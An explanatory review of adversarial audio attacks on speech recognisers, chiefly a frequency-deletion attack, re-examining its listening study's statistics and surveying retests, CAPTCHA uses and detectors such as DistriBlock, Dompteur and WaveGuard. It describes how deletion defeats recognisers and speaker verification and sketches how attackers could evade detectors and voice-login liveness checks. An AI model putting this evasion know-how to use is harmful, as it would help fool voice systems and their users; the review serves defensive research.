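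A transcribed phrase scored 1 if its phonemes matched the original exactly, and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.98 for unaltered speech and 0.90 for altered speech. A paired t-test, which compares each participant's two scores, gave p = 0.024, so a gap at least this large would arise about 2.4% of the time if the alterations had no effect. Abdullah and colleagues had chosen a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so they reported no significant difference and concluded that the alterations "create no obstacle for human comprehension".

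### What 61 listeners can settle

That conclusion doesn't follow, because failing to find enough evidence of a difference with this kind of test doesn't show that two things are equal. A very small study would almost never find a difference, however bad the audio.

The published figures allow a closer look. An average of 0.98 among 61 people means that 60 were right, and an average of 0.90 means that 55 were. Only one way of pairing these scores reproduces the published test result, t = 2.315:

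| | Altered speech right | Altered speech wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech right | 55 | 5 |
| Unaltered speech wrong | 0 | 1 |

The result therefore depends on five people who understood the unaltered speech but not the altered speech. The drop is 5/61, or 8.2 percentage points, and the 99% confidence interval that matches the chosen threshold runs from about −1 to +18 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference wasn't significant, but it also includes a loss of one phrase in six. To show that the two kinds of speech are about equally intelligible, the researchers would have had to name the largest drop they considered harmless, say five points, and show that the whole interval lay below it.

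At 0.05, the threshold that most studies use, the t-test's p-value of 0.024 would have made the difference significant, and the abstract could not have claimed that it wasn't. A strict threshold makes false discoveries rarer, so it is a sensible precaution when researchers hope to find an effect, but these researchers hoped to find none, and the strict threshold made that result more likely.

They defend the 0.01 threshold as part of their sample size calculation, which called for 51 participants. But they give the effect size in that calculation as 0.05, meaning an average difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect that small would take about 4,700 people. A sample of 51 fits an effect size of 0.5, so 0.05 is probably a misprint. The effect size they observed was about 0.3, which a study with 61 participants and a threshold of 0.01 has about a 37% chance of detecting.

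The evidence for a difference is also weaker than p = 0.024 suggests, because a t-test is a rough tool for scores that are all 0 or 1. A simpler test uses only the five people with unequal scores. If each were equally likely to do better or worse on the altered speech, the chance of all five differing in the same direction would be 2·(1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. By this test the difference isn't significant at 0.05 either, so the study doesn't show whether the deletion makes speech harder to understand.

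The averages also disagree with the paper's own table, which gives results separately for a male and a female voice:

| | Male voice | Female voice | Both voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 60 of 61 | 60 of 61 | 98.4% |
| Altered | 56 of 61 | 61 of 61 | 95.9% |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.) The average of 0.90 for altered speech is lower than the score for either voice, which is impossible if it combines them. The gap is 8.2 points using the averages and 2.5 points using the table. Even the male voice alone gives 56 right answers, one more than the average implies. The unaltered average agrees with the table, so the error may be a single miscounted answer, but with only five people in the study, one answer can affect the result.

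Abdullah and colleagues also graded the complete transcripts by hand, without separating altered from unaltered passages. They found 11% of the transcripts incorrect, mostly because sentences were missing from the beginning. Some participants may have started typing late. Two of the altered phrases, "How are you?" and "How's work going?", sound like the opening of a conversation, so a late start could also explain some of the errors on altered speech.

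Those phrases are also easy to guess. Anyone who hears "I am really" and "to hear that" can fill in "sorry". The word-level attack had used isolated words, which give a listener no such context. What appears to be a recogniser's transcript of the altered "How are you?" is correct, so the attack on that phrase may have failed. A listening test should include only recordings that fooled a recogniser, since milder deletions leave speech easier for both people and recognisers to understand.

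In *Attacks as Defenses*, Abdullah and colleagues themselves write that a later method has "much higher human intelligibility" than the original deletion attack. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original attack caused listeners no difficulty.

### Understandable or unnoticeable?

The Kenansville paper claims that people can still understand its altered audio. It also makes the stronger claim that the changes are "imperceptible" and that listeners can't distinguish the altered recording from the original. The phone study tested only whether people understood the audio, because a participant could have transcribed every word correctly while thinking that the line was terrible.

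Only some uses of the attack require listeners to miss the change. Someone who passes off an altered recording as genuine needs listeners to notice nothing odd, but a dissident who has agreed with a friend to use the attack needs only to be understood.

An ABX test is the usual way to check whether listeners notice a change. The listener hears the original (A), the altered version (B) and a copy of one of them (X), then says which one X matches. Someone who can't hear the difference will be right half the time. If listeners are right in 75% of trials, they probably heard the difference in half of them and guessed correctly in half of the rest. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) used both an ABX test and a transcription test, with audio and multimedia experts as listeners. The deletion attack also needs both tests, because a good score on one doesn't imply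 a good score on the other.

Whether listeners notice the change would depend on how they hear the audio. A traditional phone line removes everything above 4,000 Hz, so a listener on the phone can't tell that the attack deleted components above that frequency. The same deletion might be obvious over headphones.

### Why a codec's error is a poor yardstick

For the word-level results, Abdullah and colleagues mention listening to recordings only at an MSE of 0.01, where they heard no loss of quality. Otherwise they accepted any recording whose MSE was below the average for GSM phone compression. Two changes with the same MSE can harm intelligibility by different amounts, which this rule ignores.

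Delay is the simplest example. If the toy frame 0, 3, 2, 3, 0, −3, −2, −3 repeats and arrives one sample late, it becomes −3, 0, 3, 2, 3, 0, −3, −2. The MSE is 5, almost as much as the 5.5 from replacing the frame with silence. At 8,000 samples a second, the delay is an eighth of a millisecond, which no listener would notice. Phone codecs and networks delay speech and often change its volume. Unless someone corrects for both changes before comparing the recordings, they raise the MSE without making the speech harder to follow. The deletion attack causes neither change, so all of its MSE comes from missing speech. A GSM call and a deletion with the same MSE could therefore differ greatly in how much speech is left.

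A fixed MSE limit also allows proportionally more distortion in quiet recordings than in loud ones. Suppose that samples run from −1 to 1 and a softly recorded word has a power of 0.009, which is not unusual. Replacing the whole word with silence removes all the speech but gives an MSE of only 0.009, which is below the 0.01 at which Abdullah and colleagues heard no loss of quality.

SNR avoids the second problem, but it doesn't measure what listeners hear either. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* limits its attacks by SNR but describes this limit as "not a perceptual guarantee", so it adds an attack shaped to human hearing.

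### The retest on audiobook speech

In their 2022 comparison of attacks, Olivier and Raj applied the DFT version of the deletion attack to LibriSpeech's "clean" test recordings, which are clearly read audiobook sentences. They set the attack's strength by SNR instead of using queries to tune it to each recording. They tested it on the same seven recognisers as in their transfer tests: two LSTM models, two Transformers and three versions of wav2vec 2.0.

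The attack did not significantly raise any recogniser's WER at an SNR above 20 dB. Below 20 dB it did cause errors, but Olivier and Raj found the changes easy to hear. They treat 20 dB as the rough minimum SNR for a change that doesn't disturb comprehension, and 30 to 40 dB as the range where a change becomes imperceptible.

Both their judgement of the audio and the original claim that a deletion with an MSE of 0.01 caused no perceptible loss rest on the researchers' own listening. They judged whether the change was noticeable, and a deletion at 15 dB may be easy to hear but still leave every word clear.

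Olivier and Raj caution that the two papers measure distortion differently and that the original paper used lower-quality recordings. Their retest therefore shows that the effect doesn't extend to every kind of speech, but the original measurements may still be correct.

### Three strengths and seven recognisers

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) give more detailed numbers in *DistriBlock*, a paper on detecting attacks. To test their detector, they used Olivier and Raj's code to run the deletion attack at three strengths on seven recognisers in four languages. Each test used 100 recordings of at most five seconds.

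The attack's strength setting, s, is in decibels. The program deletes the weakest frequencies until their combined power reaches 10^(−s/10) of the recording's total. A setting of 25 removes at most 0.3% of the power, 15 removes 3.2%, and 10 removes 10%. A lower setting therefore means a stronger attack. The mean squared error (MSE) equals the deleted power, so the setting is also roughly the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

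| Recogniser | Unaltered | Setting 25 | Setting 15 | Setting 10 | Background noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 15.7% | 21.0% | 46.4% | 73.2% | 31.7% |
| LSTM, English | 5.4% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 49.9% | 8.5% |
| LSTM with language model, English | 4.2% | 5.3% | 19.9% | 49.3% | 5.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 4.4% | 5.1% | 22.0% | 62.4% | 8.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 8.7% | 10.6% | 26.7% | 49.3% | 16.1% |
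| Transformer, Mandarin | 4.8% | 8.5% | 44.0% | 73.8% | 7.4% |
| Transformer with language model, English | 3.1% | 4.0% | 13.7% | 40.7% | 11.9% |

(All figures are WERs. The last column comes from the same recordings with recorded everyday noise added and no attack.)

At a setting of 25, the attack raised the WER by 0.8 to 5.4 points, in line with Olivier and Raj's result. Pizarro and colleagues chose the setting of 10 for their main tests because only that setting posed "a genuine threat". They add that all the untargeted attacks they tried produced noise that people would easily notice, though they did not test this on listeners.

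At a setting of 15, between 46% and 88% of the transcripts contained at least one error, compared with 20% to 52% for unaltered speech. The attack is fairly strong if any wrong output counts as a success, but weak for hiding a particular keyword, because the English recognisers still transcribed about four words out of five correctly.

The change is large at the strongest setting. Pizarro and colleagues also report the segmental SNR, which is the average of the SNRs of short stretches. Take a recording with one loud stretch of power 1 and one quiet stretch of power 0.001, and suppose the change has a power of 0.001 in each. The ordinary SNR is 27 dB, because the loud stretch dominates. The segmental SNR is the average of 30 and 0, or 15 dB, which better reflects that the change is as strong as the sound in the quiet stretch. At a setting of 10, the segmental SNR was 1.3 dB for the English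 recordings and about −6 dB for the Italian and German ones. A negative value means that the change was stronger than the speech in a typical stretch. Deletion can cause this in near-silent passages, where it can add sound.

The noise column provides a comparison that the original study lacked. By segmental SNR, the background noise in the Mandarin recordings was slightly stronger than the deletion at a setting of 10 (5.3 dB compared with 6.2 dB), but the noise raised the Transformer's WER only from 4.8% to 7.4%, while the deletion raised it to 73.8%. In English, the deletion changed the recordings slightly more than the noise did, but the difference is far too small to explain why WERs were 41% to 50% with the deletion and 6% to 12% with the noise. Recognisers seem to be much more sensitive to missing faint components than to added noise of similar strength, as Abdullah and colleagues argued.

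Training explains part of this. These recognisers were trained on speech with added noise, so the noise resembled their training data. They were also trained on recordings with some frequency bands removed, but this was evidently not enough to make them robust to the deletion of weak frequencies wherever they occur.

In a later test, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) also found a strong effect, with the deletion attack cutting a speaker recogniser's accuracy from 99.8% to 8.0%. Two other black-box attacks, FAKEBOB and SirenAttack, cut it to 19.8% and 18.7%. The test confirms that the deletion attack can defeat a speaker recogniser, but the accuracies don't show how audible the deletion was.

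### Whisper and later systems

Nobody appears to have published a test of the deletion attack on Whisper, a more recent speech recogniser or a language model that accepts audio. The newest recognisers tested with it in published work are the Transformers and wav2vec 2.0 models described above. Studies of newer systems test other kinds of damage.

The closest is a benchmark that Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, built from 114 test conditions. Raj, who co-wrote the 2022 retest, is also one of its authors. The conditions include background noise at 10 to 40 dB, echo, changes of speed and pitch, and low-pass and high-pass filters. The benchmark measures the damage from each as

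WER degradation = WER in the condition − WER on clean speech

Whisper was the most robust model on average, ahead of Nvidia's newer Canary. Larger models tended to be more robust than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had more training data. Like the deletion attack, the benchmark's filters remove frequencies. But a filter removes the same band throughout, much as a cheap microphone or a phone line does, while what the deletion attack removes depends on the recording. The benchmark's attacks are optimised using a model's internals and don't include the deletion attack.

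A system that handles ordinary damage well may still do badly under attack. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that Whisper copes well with random noise, but that optimised changes at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 to 45 dB made its transcripts much worse. Those changes are far smaller than any deletion discussed here. A rule-based deletion lies somewhere between random and optimised damage, since it follows a rule but isn't tuned to the model.

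Newer dictation systems already have very low error rates, from 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech in *Beyond Word Error Rate*. Several of them, including two settings of Gemini and one version of Whisper, got less than one percentage point worse when people whispered. The vocal folds don't vibrate in a whisper, so it lacks the harmonics that carry most of the energy in a normal vowel. Since these systems can work without those harmonics, they may also have some resistance to deletion. However, whispering is natural speech that was probably in their training data, and it fills the spectrum with breath noise, whereas deletion empties parts of it.

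There is even less evidence for audio language models. Ziv and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio by adding a sound, so their result doesn't show whether the system depends on faint components of the signal. A language model might use context to guess a damaged word better, or it might substitute a wrong word that fits the sentence.

The original group attacked commercial services again in 2022, using the method they consider easier on listeners. It deletes components, then clips the signal and adds noise, aiming to make the recogniser return nothing. Recordings made for one of four services (Azure, Google, IBM and Wit.ai) also worked on another in 31% to 97% of cases, depending on the pair. Deletion combined with other damage therefore still worked against commercial recognisers three years after the first paper, but it is unclear how much the deletion alone contributed.

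### What would reconcile the results?

The original and later findings may conflict less than they seem to. Much depends on the unknown scale of the original samples, because the same MSE can stand for very different SNRs:

| Average power of the speech | SNR at an MSE of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 dB |
| 0.1 | 10 dB |
| 1 | 20 dB |

If the power was about 0.1, an MSE of 0.01 would mean about 10 dB, and the results roughly agree. Abdullah and colleagues' SSA attack brought every recogniser down to 50% correct words or fewer before the MSE reached 0.01, and Pizarro and colleagues' recognisers got 41% to 74% of words wrong at around 10 dB. The two groups would then disagree only about the audio, since one heard no loss of quality at a level that the other considers easily audible. If the researchers had instead scaled each recording to a power of 1, an MSE of 0.01 would mean 20 dB, and the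 error rates would disagree too.

The type of deletion could also matter. Both sets of retests used the DFT version, but the original study found that the SSA version needed less distortion. Nobody seems to have repeated this stronger version on newer recognisers.

The choice of recordings also affects how successful the attack appears. One mistake makes the whole output wrong when a recording contains only one word, but it gives a WER of only 10% in a ten-word sentence, where context may also prevent it. Lower recording quality would also make the attack more successful, if Olivier and Raj are right that it works best on speech that is already difficult.

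An experiment could separate these explanations by applying both versions of the deletion to the original 1,000 words and to LibriSpeech sentences, at the same SNRs, and testing them on current recognisers and the 2019 ones that are still available. White noise at each SNR would serve as a control. One group of listeners would transcribe the clips that fooled a recogniser, along with unaltered versions of different clips so that nobody heard the same words twice. A second group would take an ABX test. If the first group transcribed the 10 dB clips correctly and the second picked out the altered version nearly every time, both groups of researchers would have been partly right, because the speech would still be understandable but the change would be easy to hear.

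## Can the attacks be detected or undone?

The strongest evidence against the deletion attack comes from four of the people who devised it. In 2022, they and several colleagues at the University of Florida looked for a way to protect audio CAPTCHAs, short recordings that website visitors transcribe to show they are human. Websites need audio CAPTCHAs for people who can't see picture puzzles, but programs using speech recognisers could solve the audio ones up to 98.3% of the time. An attack that ruins a recogniser's transcript but leaves the speech clear to people would help.

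Abdullah and colleagues compared 20 published attacks in *Attacks as Defenses*. They ruled out eight because the audio was inaudible, unintelligible or of poor quality. Eleven of the remaining twelve optimise a recording against a model, so they tested two of those and the deletion attack. They altered 1,000 audiobook recordings to fool DeepSpeech, then submitted them to three commercial services. The table shows how many edits separated the pronunciation of the service's transcript from that of the correct one:

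| Attack | Google | IBM | Wit.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised (Carlini and Wagner's method) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
| Optimised (P-PGD) | 13.6 | 24.5 | 19.8 |
| Deletion | 49.3 | 49.8 | 48.4 |

A larger distance makes a better CAPTCHA because a program can often work out the answer from a transcript that is nearly right, such as "too" for "2". It can even work out the answer from "crown" if the recogniser always transcribes "two" that way. The best output for a CAPTCHA is therefore no text at all. The comparison didn't hold distortion equal across the attacks, so heavier distortion could explain part of the deletion attack's lead.

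### Refilling the gaps with noise

The group then tried to break its own CAPTCHA by adding faint white noise. Deletion leaves some frequencies with no energy, which may be what causes recognition errors, and the noise restores a little energy at every frequency.

In the earlier two-tone example, deletion dropped the weak tone's band from 26 dB below the strong tone to the floor, 80 dB below it. If someone adds white noise 40 dB below the speech, and the front end has 40 bands of equal width, each band receives a fortieth of the noise, which is another 16 dB lower. The empty band therefore rises from −80 to −56 dB. Noise 20 dB below the speech would raise it to −36 dB. The tone is still missing, but the band no longer has an extreme value.

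For the test, Abdullah and colleagues used 560 recordings of letters, digits and single words. They made 230 noisy copies of each altered recording, five at each of 46 noise levels, and sent them to recognisers from Microsoft Azure, Google, IBM and Wit.ai. Without added noise, deletion succeeded against Google's recogniser on more than 90% of the recordings before the distortion reached the GSM limit. With the noisy copies, it succeeded on only about 50%. Microsoft Azure and IBM showed the same pattern, but Wit.ai did not.

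These figures probably overstate how well noise undoes the attacks, because an attack counted as a failure if even one noisy copy produced any text, right or wrong. If each of the 230 copies had an independent 0.3% chance of producing text, the attack would count as a failure for about half the recordings. Someone monitoring phone calls also wouldn't know which of the 230 transcripts to trust. They could search all of them for keywords, but that would require 230 times as much transcription and produce more false matches.

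An attacker can respond by deleting more, so the group also tested how this affects listeners. Each of 201 people recruited online transcribed three phrases of three or four words. One came from Google's reCAPTCHA, one had enough deleted to withstand the added noise, and one used a new method called Yeehaw Junction.

| Method | Average number of word errors |
|---|---|
| Yeehaw Junction | 1.21 |
| reCAPTCHA | 1.50 |
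| Deletion that survives noise | 3.09 |

More than 55% of participants left the deletion transcript blank because they couldn't understand the audio. This is a serious problem for a dissident, who needs a friend to understand the conversation even if the government can't. But the test required the recogniser to return nothing for all 230 copies, which is stricter than a dissident needs, since it would be enough for the recogniser to get the keywords wrong. The study also used only four recordings per method.

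### Flattening the peaks as well

Yeehaw Junction, also named after a place in Florida, adds two steps to deletion. After removing the weakest frequencies, the program lowers the strongest ones to a ceiling:

T = max|X(k)| − α

where α sets how much to cut off. It then adds white noise before testing the recording on a recogniser, so that it accepts only recordings that still produce no text with noise.

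Suppose a sound has DFT magnitudes of 10, 6, 2 and 0.3. Deleting everything below 0.5 leaves 10, 6, 2 and 0. With α = 5, the ceiling is also 5, so the magnitudes become 5, 5, 2 and 0. Adding noise can make the last magnitude nonzero again, but it can't restore the difference between the first two. Abdullah and colleagues argue that listeners still recognise the sound because they rely on the positions of the peaks rather than their heights. Still, listeners made 1.21 errors in three or four words, so they got about a third of the words wrong. That error rate is too high for a phone call but acceptable for a CAPTCHA, since listeners do worse on reCAPTCHA.

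Recordings made to silence Azure's recogniser also silenced each of the other three services at least 81% of the time. The paper therefore puts a program's chance of solving a six-item CAPTCHA at 0.19⁶, or about 0.005%. This assumes that the items fail independently.

The group's best small convolutional model, trained on Yeehaw Junction recordings, did much better, identifying about 51% of single items. That corresponds to 0.51⁶, or 1.8%, for six items. The paper presents this as a large improvement on the 94% success rate against earlier CAPTCHAs, but under its own threat model a CAPTCHA is broken at 1%. Stronger deletion lowered the figures to 41% and 0.5% but made the audio worse. Training can evidently overcome some of the effects of deletion and clipping.

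### Training on altered speech

The Kenansville paper had already tried training as a defence against plain deletion. Abdullah and colleagues trained models to recognise ten keywords from speech in which they kept only the DFT entries above a set share of the largest one. They then measured the accuracy on unaltered speech:

| Deletion threshold in training | Accuracy on unaltered speech |
|---|---|
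| None | 85% |
| 2% | 78.6% |
| 4% | 70.2% |
| 8% | 57.2% |
| 16% | 47.4% |
| 32% | 37.8% |

A 2% threshold removes components more than 34 dB below the strongest, and a 32% threshold removes those more than 10 dB below it. Even the mildest training worsened performance by 6.4 percentage points, with the modest gain in robustness mentioned earlier.

Abdullah and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and warn against taking it as strong evidence that training works. They counted every altered recording beyond the GSM limit as a failed attack. People might still understand some of those recordings, so the models may look more robust than they are. They also used few recordings and didn't examine how the models' settings affected the result.

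The loss of accuracy may be just as misleading. The group altered every training recording in the CAPTCHA study, which they say followed the same procedure. If the keyword models were also trained only on altered speech, some of their errors on ordinary speech occurred because their training included no examples of it. Training on a mixture of altered and unaltered speech might have reduced accuracy less.

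### Removing what people can't hear

In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) found with Kaldi that a recogniser can be trained on filtered speech without losing much accuracy. They accepted that attacks would still exist, but wanted to make them audible by stopping attackers from hiding changes in parts of the sound that people can't hear.

A component can be inaudible because it is too faint, or because a louder sound close to it in frequency or time masks it. Using the hearing model behind MPEG-1 audio compression, Dompteur calculates a threshold H(n,k) for every frame n and frequency k. It sets a component to zero if its level S(n,k) satisfies

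S(n,k) ≤ H(n,k) + Φ

Raising the margin Φ, in decibels, makes the filter stricter. Where the threshold is 30 dB, the filter keeps a 40 dB component if Φ = 0 but removes it if Φ = 14. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

Eisenhofer and colleagues trained Kaldi from scratch on about 81 hours of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. With Φ = 0, they compared it with an unmodified version:

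| Training speech | WER, ordinary speech | WER, inaudible parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Inaudible parts removed | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Inaudible parts and outer frequencies removed | 6.33% | 6.10% |

The filter is in effect a mild deletion attack guided by human hearing. It raised the unmodified recogniser's WER by 2.8 percentage points, or almost half, which supports the Florida group's hypothesis that recognisers use detail people don't need. The deletion attack at full strength raises WER far more. Once the recogniser was trained on filtered speech, the same removal changed its WER by 0.3 points or less. Even with Φ = 14, which also removes audible components, the WER was 7.83%.

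This is encouraging for defending against deletion, although the team did not test that attack. In the tests by Pizarro and colleagues, deletion caused many errors only when it was strong enough to remove a lot of audible sound. A model trained with a high Φ might also stay accurate despite some of that loss.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested a targeted attack by someone who knows everything about the system, including the filter. The attacker tried to make the system transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report".

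| System | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

With a higher margin, the attack succeeded less often and had to add much louder sound. In a listening test with 355 participants, people easily told the attack recordings from the originals. The paper's main figure, an average of 24.33 dB more noise, is less reliable than it appears because it compares 37 successful attacks on unmodified Kaldi, made with a version of the attack that hides the added sound, with only two on Dompteur at Φ = 12.

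The 0 out of 50 may also reflect a weak search. The attack program improves a recording by calculating how each component affects the output. If the filter has set a component to zero, its calculated effect is also zero, so the calculation doesn't show that making the component louder would bring it back. Larger steps helped at Φ = 6, where the attack succeeded on 10 recordings with the smallest step size and 43 with the largest. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that other recordings or better strategies might succeed. They also point out that no filter can stop an attacker from playing the command aloud.

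### Comparing half a transcript with the whole

A defender may be able to flag an attacked recording even if they can't repair it. One method transcribes the whole recording and its first half separately, then checks whether the transcript of the first half matches the beginning of the full transcript. An optimised attack often fails this check because the added sound was designed to produce a sentence from the complete recording.

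Detection studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean recording. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In its original study, the method scored 0.936 on earlier attacks. Abdullah and colleagues tested it on the deletion attack, using 266 altered and 534 unaltered TIMIT recordings and Google's recogniser, and got 0.527.

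Deletion damages the whole recording without adding a new sentence to it. If the system transcribes "turn off the heat" as "ten of the feet", it will probably still transcribe the first half alone as "ten of", which matches the start of the full transcript.

For 20% of the altered recordings, Google returned empty transcripts for both versions. The detector would have accepted these recordings as clean because the two transcripts match, and Abdullah and colleagues left them out. A system could instead treat an empty transcript of loud speech as suspicious. If it ranked all of these recordings as more suspicious than every clean one, the AUC would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.527 = 0.62, which is still poor.

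An empty transcript could also mean that the recording contains only noise. In the CAPTCHA study, the group used DeepSpeech's internal activations to tell the two cases apart. They found the centre of the activations for ordinary noise and flagged any recording whose activations were too far from it. On Yeehaw Junction recordings, 89% of the flagged recordings were CAPTCHAs (precision), and the detector caught 89% of the CAPTCHAs (recall). The chance of missing all six items in one CAPTCHA would then be 0.11⁶, or about two in a million. The abstract gives a figure a hundred times higher because it leaves out a percent sign. The method needs access to the recogniser's internals, which its owner has. It would miss cases where plain deletion produces wrong words instead of an empty transcript, which happens often.

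### Unusual output probabilities

DistriBlock, the detector that Pizarro and colleagues built, uses the probabilities from which a recogniser chooses its output. At each step, the recogniser assigns a probability to every letter or word piece in its vocabulary. Under attack, these probabilities tend to be spread more evenly. With a vocabulary of four, for example:

| | Probabilities | Entropy | Median |
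|---|---|---|---|
| Clear choice | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Unclear choice | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.25 |

Entropy, −Σ p·ln p, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. DistriBlock calculates measures like this for each step, then combines each measure's values into one score for the whole recording. The simplest version learns the normal range of one score from clean speech and flags anything outside it. Averaging the medians worked slightly better than averaging the entropies, which surprised Pizarro and colleagues. Another version feeds all the scores into a small neural network.

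They compared DistriBlock with the half-transcript method and with "noise flooding", which measures how much random noise it takes to change the output. These are the average AUCs for seven recognisers:

| Detector | Optimised targeted attack | Deletion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Half transcript | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Noise flooding | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DistriBlock, one score | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DistriBlock, neural network | 0.99 | 0.92 |

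The neural network was trained only on the targeted attack, so deletion tested it on an attack it had not seen. The half-transcript method also did much better here than in the Florida test. Pizarro and colleagues used different recognisers and their strongest deletion setting, and either could explain the difference. A milder deletion would probably disturb the output probabilities less and be harder to detect.

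A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still raise many false alarms. Pizarro and colleagues aimed for thresholds that would flag at most 1% of clean recordings and catch at least half of the attacks. For untargeted attacks, including deletion, they couldn't achieve both. The neural network flagged 15% of clean recordings on average, and the one-score version flagged 49%. Suppose a government monitors 10,000 calls, ten of them altered, and its detector catches eight but also flags 15% of the unaltered calls. The government would have to check about 1,500 unaltered calls to find those eight.

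### Rebuilding the audio from its features

*WaveGuard* (2021) describes a detector that transforms a recording and compares the transcripts from before and after. One of its transformations computes a mel spectrogram and then turns it back into sound. This removes fine detail, including much of the sound that an optimised attack adds. Ordinary speech still gives a similar transcript after the conversion, so a large difference suggests an attack.

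An attacker who knows about the conversion can look for an added sound that survives it, but that sound is harder to keep quiet. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), a study of CAPTCHAs based on optimised attacks, reports that WaveGuard detected recordings from four attacks with high success. To get past the versions of WaveGuard that rebuild sound from MFCCs or linear prediction, the attacker had to change samples by more than 2,000. If these are 16-bit samples, 2,000 is about 6% of the largest possible value.

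This approach works better against attacks on the model than against attacks on the front end. A hidden command made by reversing windows has nearly the same mel spectrogram as ordinary speech, so the rebuilt sound should give the same transcript and the attack should go undetected. Deletion leaves gaps that also appear in the mel spectrogram, and rebuilding the sound would preserve many of them.

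The feature-vocoder attack that Liao and colleagues presented in 2026 changes the features themselves, which may be why much of its effect survived WaveGuard.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences work on existing attack recordings but fail once an attacker designs new ones to avoid them. The tests described so far differ in whether they allowed for this:

| Defence | Attack tested | Attacker who knows the defence |
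|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | Deletion | Tested: the attacker deletes more |
| Training on altered speech | Deletion | Tested only at different strengths |
| Dompteur | Targeted | Tested with full knowledge |
| Half transcript | Deletion | Not tested, but ordinary deletion evaded it anyway |
| DistriBlock | Targeted and deletion | Tested for the targeted attack only |
| WaveGuard | Optimised | Tested |

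Pizarro and colleagues took recordings that already fooled a recogniser and adjusted them until their scores looked normal. DistriBlock's accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. But the adjusted recordings were much noisier. On the Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 model, for example, the segmental SNR dropped from 22 to −4 dB.

They used that noise for a second check, which filters the recording and flags it if the transcript changes a lot. It identified up to 97% of recordings correctly, but they didn't test an attacker who also prepares for the filter. The check may also be useless against deletion, because one of its two filters suppresses faint components, and a recording that has already lost them should change less than ordinary speech.

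Later optimised attacks evaded the half-transcript method. Pizarro and colleagues cite a 2020 study whose recordings kept the two transcripts consistent. In the most recent adaptive test, by Nafez and colleagues in October 2026, attacks regained part of their effect when the attackers copied the TransferBreaker defence. A useful next test would be a deletion attack designed to keep DistriBlock's scores normal. The attacker could try several combinations of deleted components and keep one that gives a wrong transcript with clear-cut probabilities.

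### Noise that a detector takes for speech

Hidden commands need different defences, because the recogniser transcribes them correctly. Their output probabilities may look normal, and the transcript is a plausible command.

Voice activity detectors are meant to separate speech from noise, but one classified as speech all 36 attack recordings that Abdullah and colleagues tested it on in their 2019 paper on hidden voice attacks. These detectors rely on features such as energy and the shape of the spectrum, which the attack preserves so that the recogniser will accept the audio. A detector tuned to reject such recordings might also reject ordinary speech with similar features.

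A better detector would examine what the front end discards. Reversing audio in 2 ms windows creates 500 joins a second, and the waveform jumps suddenly at many of them. The detector could look for those jumps in the raw samples, although an attacker could vary the window length or smooth the joins.

Loudspeaker detection looks for signs that a sound came from a loudspeaker and not a person's mouth, such as distortion or unusual energy at very low frequencies. This defence could work even if the features match the original command's perfectly, because an attacker who rearranges the command's phases still has to play it through a loudspeaker. It needs the sound as the microphone picked it up, before the front end filters out these signs. It doesn't help when an attacker submits a file directly to a speech service, and it could reject a legitimate user whose voice reaches the device through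 another loudspeaker.

Liveness checks instead require evidence that a person is speaking at that moment, for example by requesting a random phrase. This stops an attacker who has only a prepared recording, but is weaker against one who can generate the phrase in a copy of the victim's voice, since the alterations take less than a second. Kassis and Hengartner's attack, described earlier, usually got past such a login within a few attempts. Repeating a random phrase before every voice assistant command would also be a nuisance, so the check makes most sense for risky actions such as making payments or unlocking a door.
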